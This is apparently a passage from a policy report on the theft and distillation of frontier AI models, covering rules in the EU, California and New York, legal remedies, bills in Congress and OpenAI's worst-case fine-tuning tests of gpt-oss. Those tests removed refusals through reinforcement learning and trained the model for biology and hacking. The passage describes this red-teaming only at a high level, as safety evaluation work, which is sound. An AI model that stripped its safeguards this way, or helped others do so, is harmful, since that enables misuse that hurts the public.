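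The Code exempts a model that is less capable than one anybody can already download. This is sensible because stealing such a model would gain the thief little beyond what is already free. The Code does not set a security level, but METR's *Safety Security Framework*, a template for developers from a non-profit that tests AI models, sets SL3 as the minimum.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies most strictly to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from theft or tampering by insiders and outsiders. OpenAI wrote a separate document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, in response to SB 53 and the EU Code, CIO Dive reported in May 2026.

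New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to SB 53. A bill under negotiation in the US Senate could override both state laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft would also let the federal government block the release of unsafe models. Blocking a release could keep a dangerous model off the market, but someone could still steal its weights from the developer's machines.

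The rules differ most on what a developer must report after a theft. Under the EU Code, a signatory should tell the EU's AI Office within five days of learning that somebody has taken its weights. California's SB 53 allows 15 days, and requires a report of stolen weights only if the theft leads to death or injury. If a foreign government quietly stole a company's weights and nobody was hurt, the company might therefore have to tell the EU but not California. New York's deadline is 72 hours.

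None of the three requires developers to prevent distillation. The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 came closest. It covered some models made by distilling a very large one, if the computing cost more than $5 million. Their makers would have had the same safety duties as other developers, but the act would not have forbidden distillation. A company with no business in New York could have ignored it.

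### Remedies after an escape

A developer's quickest remedy is to enforce its contract with customers. OpenAI and Anthropic can ban an account for breaking their terms, but the distiller keeps the answers it has already saved. The developer can also sue for breach of contract, but a company that bought other people's conversations from a transfer station never agreed to the terms.

Trade-secret law fits stolen weights well. A US court can order a known thief to stop using the files and destroy them, but it has much less power once the files are public, because public information is no longer secret. Distillation is a harder case. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* calls it a novel question whether answers extracted in bulk count as trade secrets. *美国加速立法应对'对抗性蒸馏'* (2026), from the Chinese technology site Huxiu, adds that the developer would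 have to prove that those answers gave a competitor's model its abilities.

According to Just Security, the US law against unauthorised computer access may fit distillation better, since the distillers used false credentials to get round restrictions. But prosecutors would struggle to bring anyone in China to trial. Copyright is weaker still, because American law protects only works with a human author. That probably excludes most of a model's answers, and whether weights qualify is unsettled. Copyright notices can still get websites to take files down, as Meta's did with LLaMA.

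The nearest legal equivalent of a recall is an order to delete a model. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app, delete facial-recognition models that it had trained on users' pictures without proper consent. A similar order could in principle make a company that American authorities can reach delete an imitator from its servers, but it could not remove copies that people elsewhere had already downloaded.

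Sanctions and export controls are aimed at companies beyond the reach of American courts. Just Security proposes three stages:

1. The Commerce Department would put DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on the Entity List, so that suppliers would need a licence, normally refused, to sell them American technology.
2. The president would declare a national emergency over the copying of American AI. The order would stop US cloud companies from selling these developers computing for training. It would also allow sanctions on individual researchers and on the operators of transfer stations.
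3. If the copying continued, the government would freeze the developers' American assets, forbid Americans to deal with them, and threaten foreign cloud companies that still served them.

Each stage would come with conditions for lifting it, because the aim is to change the companies' behaviour. Just Security accepts that China could retaliate by restricting exports of rare earths, which the United States cannot easily replace. Businesses that have built on Chinese models would suffer too.

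The case of Zhipu, now called Z.ai, already provides some evidence on the first stage. The Commerce Department put the company on the Entity List in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military. US agencies accuse it of distilling American models as late as mid-2026, and it released GLM-5.3 that August. The listing may have slowed Z.ai down, but it did not stop the company from training a strong model or giving it away. Just Security explains that listed companies get round such controls by renting chips abroad through intermediaries, carrying training data to foreign data centres, and setting up new subsidiaries within weeks.

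Sanctions mainly affect a developer's next model. A developer short of chips will take longer to train a successor, but people will keep using the model it has already published.

| Remedy | Does it remove a copy? | Does it slow use or further copying? | Whom can it punish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account ban | No | Yes, until the distiller gets new accounts | Customers |
| Trade-secret lawsuit over weights | Yes, if the court can reach the holder and the files are not public | Yes, in the same cases | Known thieves |
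| Copyright notice | Only from websites that comply | A little | Hardly anyone |
| Deletion order | Yes, from a company within reach | Yes | That company |
| Criminal charges | Only if the police seize it | Perhaps, by deterring others | People the police can arrest |
| Export controls and sanctions | No | Yes, mainly by delaying the next model | Foreign developers and their suppliers |

### Bills in Congress

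The main US bill on distillation is the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, H.R. 8283, which would use export controls and sanctions to penalize foreign companies for copying. Huxiu reported in July 2026 that the House of Representatives had passed it. It had apparently not become law by mid-November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) still urged the government to pass it. Hansen argues that the act would give the United States more time to develop its models safely. It would do so only if the threat of sanctions deterred companies that have so far found ways round them.

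The AI Cyber Defense Act, which two members of the House introduced in October, would direct NIST, the US standards agency, to write voluntary guidance on preventing distillation by organisations from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Johnson (2026) notes in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* that NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from the ordinary sharing that open-weight developers depend on. That may be difficult because both use the same training method. They differ in who gave permission and how the student model's developer got the answers.

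Pat Harrigan, one of the sponsors, told Johnson that rivals can stay 6 to 12 months behind American companies for 5 to 10% of the cost. If that is right, voluntary guidance will not change the incentive to copy, though it could make copying more expensive.

A House committee wants higher civil and criminal penalties, which would work best against resellers with property or staff in the United States. According to ASIS's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*, the committee found about 11,000 modified copies on GitHub of two public software projects that transfer stations use to pass on requests. Shutting down one operator would therefore leave plenty of others with the same tools.

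### OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss

If the law can rarely undo an escape, a developer has good reason to ask in advance what a thief could do with its model. OpenAI had to ask this about gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it planned to publish, and it argues in the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that a proper assessment must cover the ways an attacker could feasibly modify the model.

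Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, describe the tests. They imagined an attacker with skilled staff, good training software and at least a million dollars to spend on computing, but without the means to build such a model from nothing. Then they played the attacker themselves, in three steps:

1. They removed the refusals by using reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with dangerous requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities.
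2. They trained a version to be as good as possible at dangerous biology. It learned to use a web browser while working through specialist questions. Because the model was weak at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, they had another model, o3, insert errors into real procedures and trained gpt-oss to spot them.
3. They trained another version for hacking, on 264 puzzles from security competitions. It had a command line and a browser, but they blocked websites that contained the solutions.

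They compared the results with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below High in both areas, and with open-weight models that people could already download.

| Test | Compared with o3 | Compared with other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical biological knowledge | One point better | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
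| Written questions on making biological threats | Worse | No clear difference |
| Solving problems with unpublished procedures | Worse | Better |
| Four outside biology tests, on average | About the same | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Professional-level hacking puzzles | Worse | Not compared |
| Attacks on simulated networks | Neither succeeded without hints | Not compared |

Most of the improvement in biology came from removing the refusals and adding the browser. The hacking training made little difference. The original model had never refused the hacking tasks, and the trained one did not try the browser 74% of the time. It mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up on a promising approach too soon. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve 75% of them.

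OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that even the retrained model did not reach High, and the company published the weights. The comparison with other open models probably overstated the added risk, because Wallace and colleagues did not retrain those models in the same way. But a real attacker with better data or software might make gpt-oss more capable than they did. Wallace and colleagues also warned of the slow build-up of risk described earlier.

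### Whether to test closed models the same way

Developers already do part of this for closed models. OpenAI's framework calls for tests that approach the most a capable attacker could get out of a model, and Wallace and colleagues used a version of o3 without refusals in their biology comparisons. The EU Code calls on signatories to match the methods of likely misusers and mentions fine-tuning among them. The full procedure would add a serious attempt to train the model to do harm, as a thief could.

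The main argument for doing so is that a closed model's rating may otherwise be too low. Suppose a model falls just short of a threshold in its normal form but would cross it after a million dollars' worth of extra training. Under a framework like OpenAI's, the developer would give it the weaker protection, even though a thief could train it into a model that needs the stronger protection. A customer might do the same through a fine-tuning service, without stealing the weights.

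One argument against the test is that thieves will probably never steal most closed models, and many could not afford to retrain one if they did. Cost is another objection, since expert data on biological weapons is hard to collect. The test also creates a model with no refusals and extra dangerous skills, which would be worth stealing until the developer deleted it.

Delaying a product can cost far more than the test that delays it, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of escaping, and the test has a 10% chance of leading to a change that would prevent the resulting harm. A $10 million test is then worth running if the expected harm from an escape exceeds $2 billion. Under OpenAI's framework, harm is severe if it costs hundreds of billions of dollars, so a 1% chance of a $200 billion disaster after an escape would be enough to justify the test. But if the test also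 delayed a product that earned $100 million a week by two weeks, the total cost would be $210 million, and the chance of disaster would have to be 21%.

The delay in this example costs 20 times as much as the test and keeps a useful model from people such as the defenders who used Mythos Preview to find software flaws. But a closed developer can run the test without delaying release. An open-weight developer has to finish the test before it publishes, because publishing puts the weights beyond its control. A closed model's weights can be stolen as soon as they exist, so withholding the product from customers does little to prevent theft. The closed developer should test a late version during training and use the result mainly to decide how well to guard the weights and which cloud companies may hold a copy.

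Acting on a bad test result may be more of a burden than running the test. OpenAI reported that raising the security of its research environments in the summer of 2026 brought "great cost and delays" and left many projects paused until it could move them to safer systems. A company that expects this might prefer not to run the test, so regulators or outside reviewers have a reason to ask for it.

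Removing refusals and adding tools produced most of the gain in gpt-oss, so a developer could save money by doing just that for every major model first, then attempting the full retraining only for those that came near a threshold. However, gpt-oss failed at hacking largely because it was a poor agent. Specialised training might add more to a model like Astra, which solved every task in the public ExploitBench test a year later, or there might be little left to add. Nobody appears to have published a comparable study of a leading closed model.

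Distillation needs a different test, because someone copying a model this way has only its answers. The developer could collect its own model's answers through the API, as a customer would, train an open-weight model on them, and measure how much better that model became at dangerous tasks. This would give a direct estimate of r, the share of a dangerous skill that imitators could have by the time of a recall. Kaunismaa and colleagues found that harmless-looking answers can pass on dangerous skills, which suggests that the developer should include ordinary chemistry and programming questions as well as forbidden ones.
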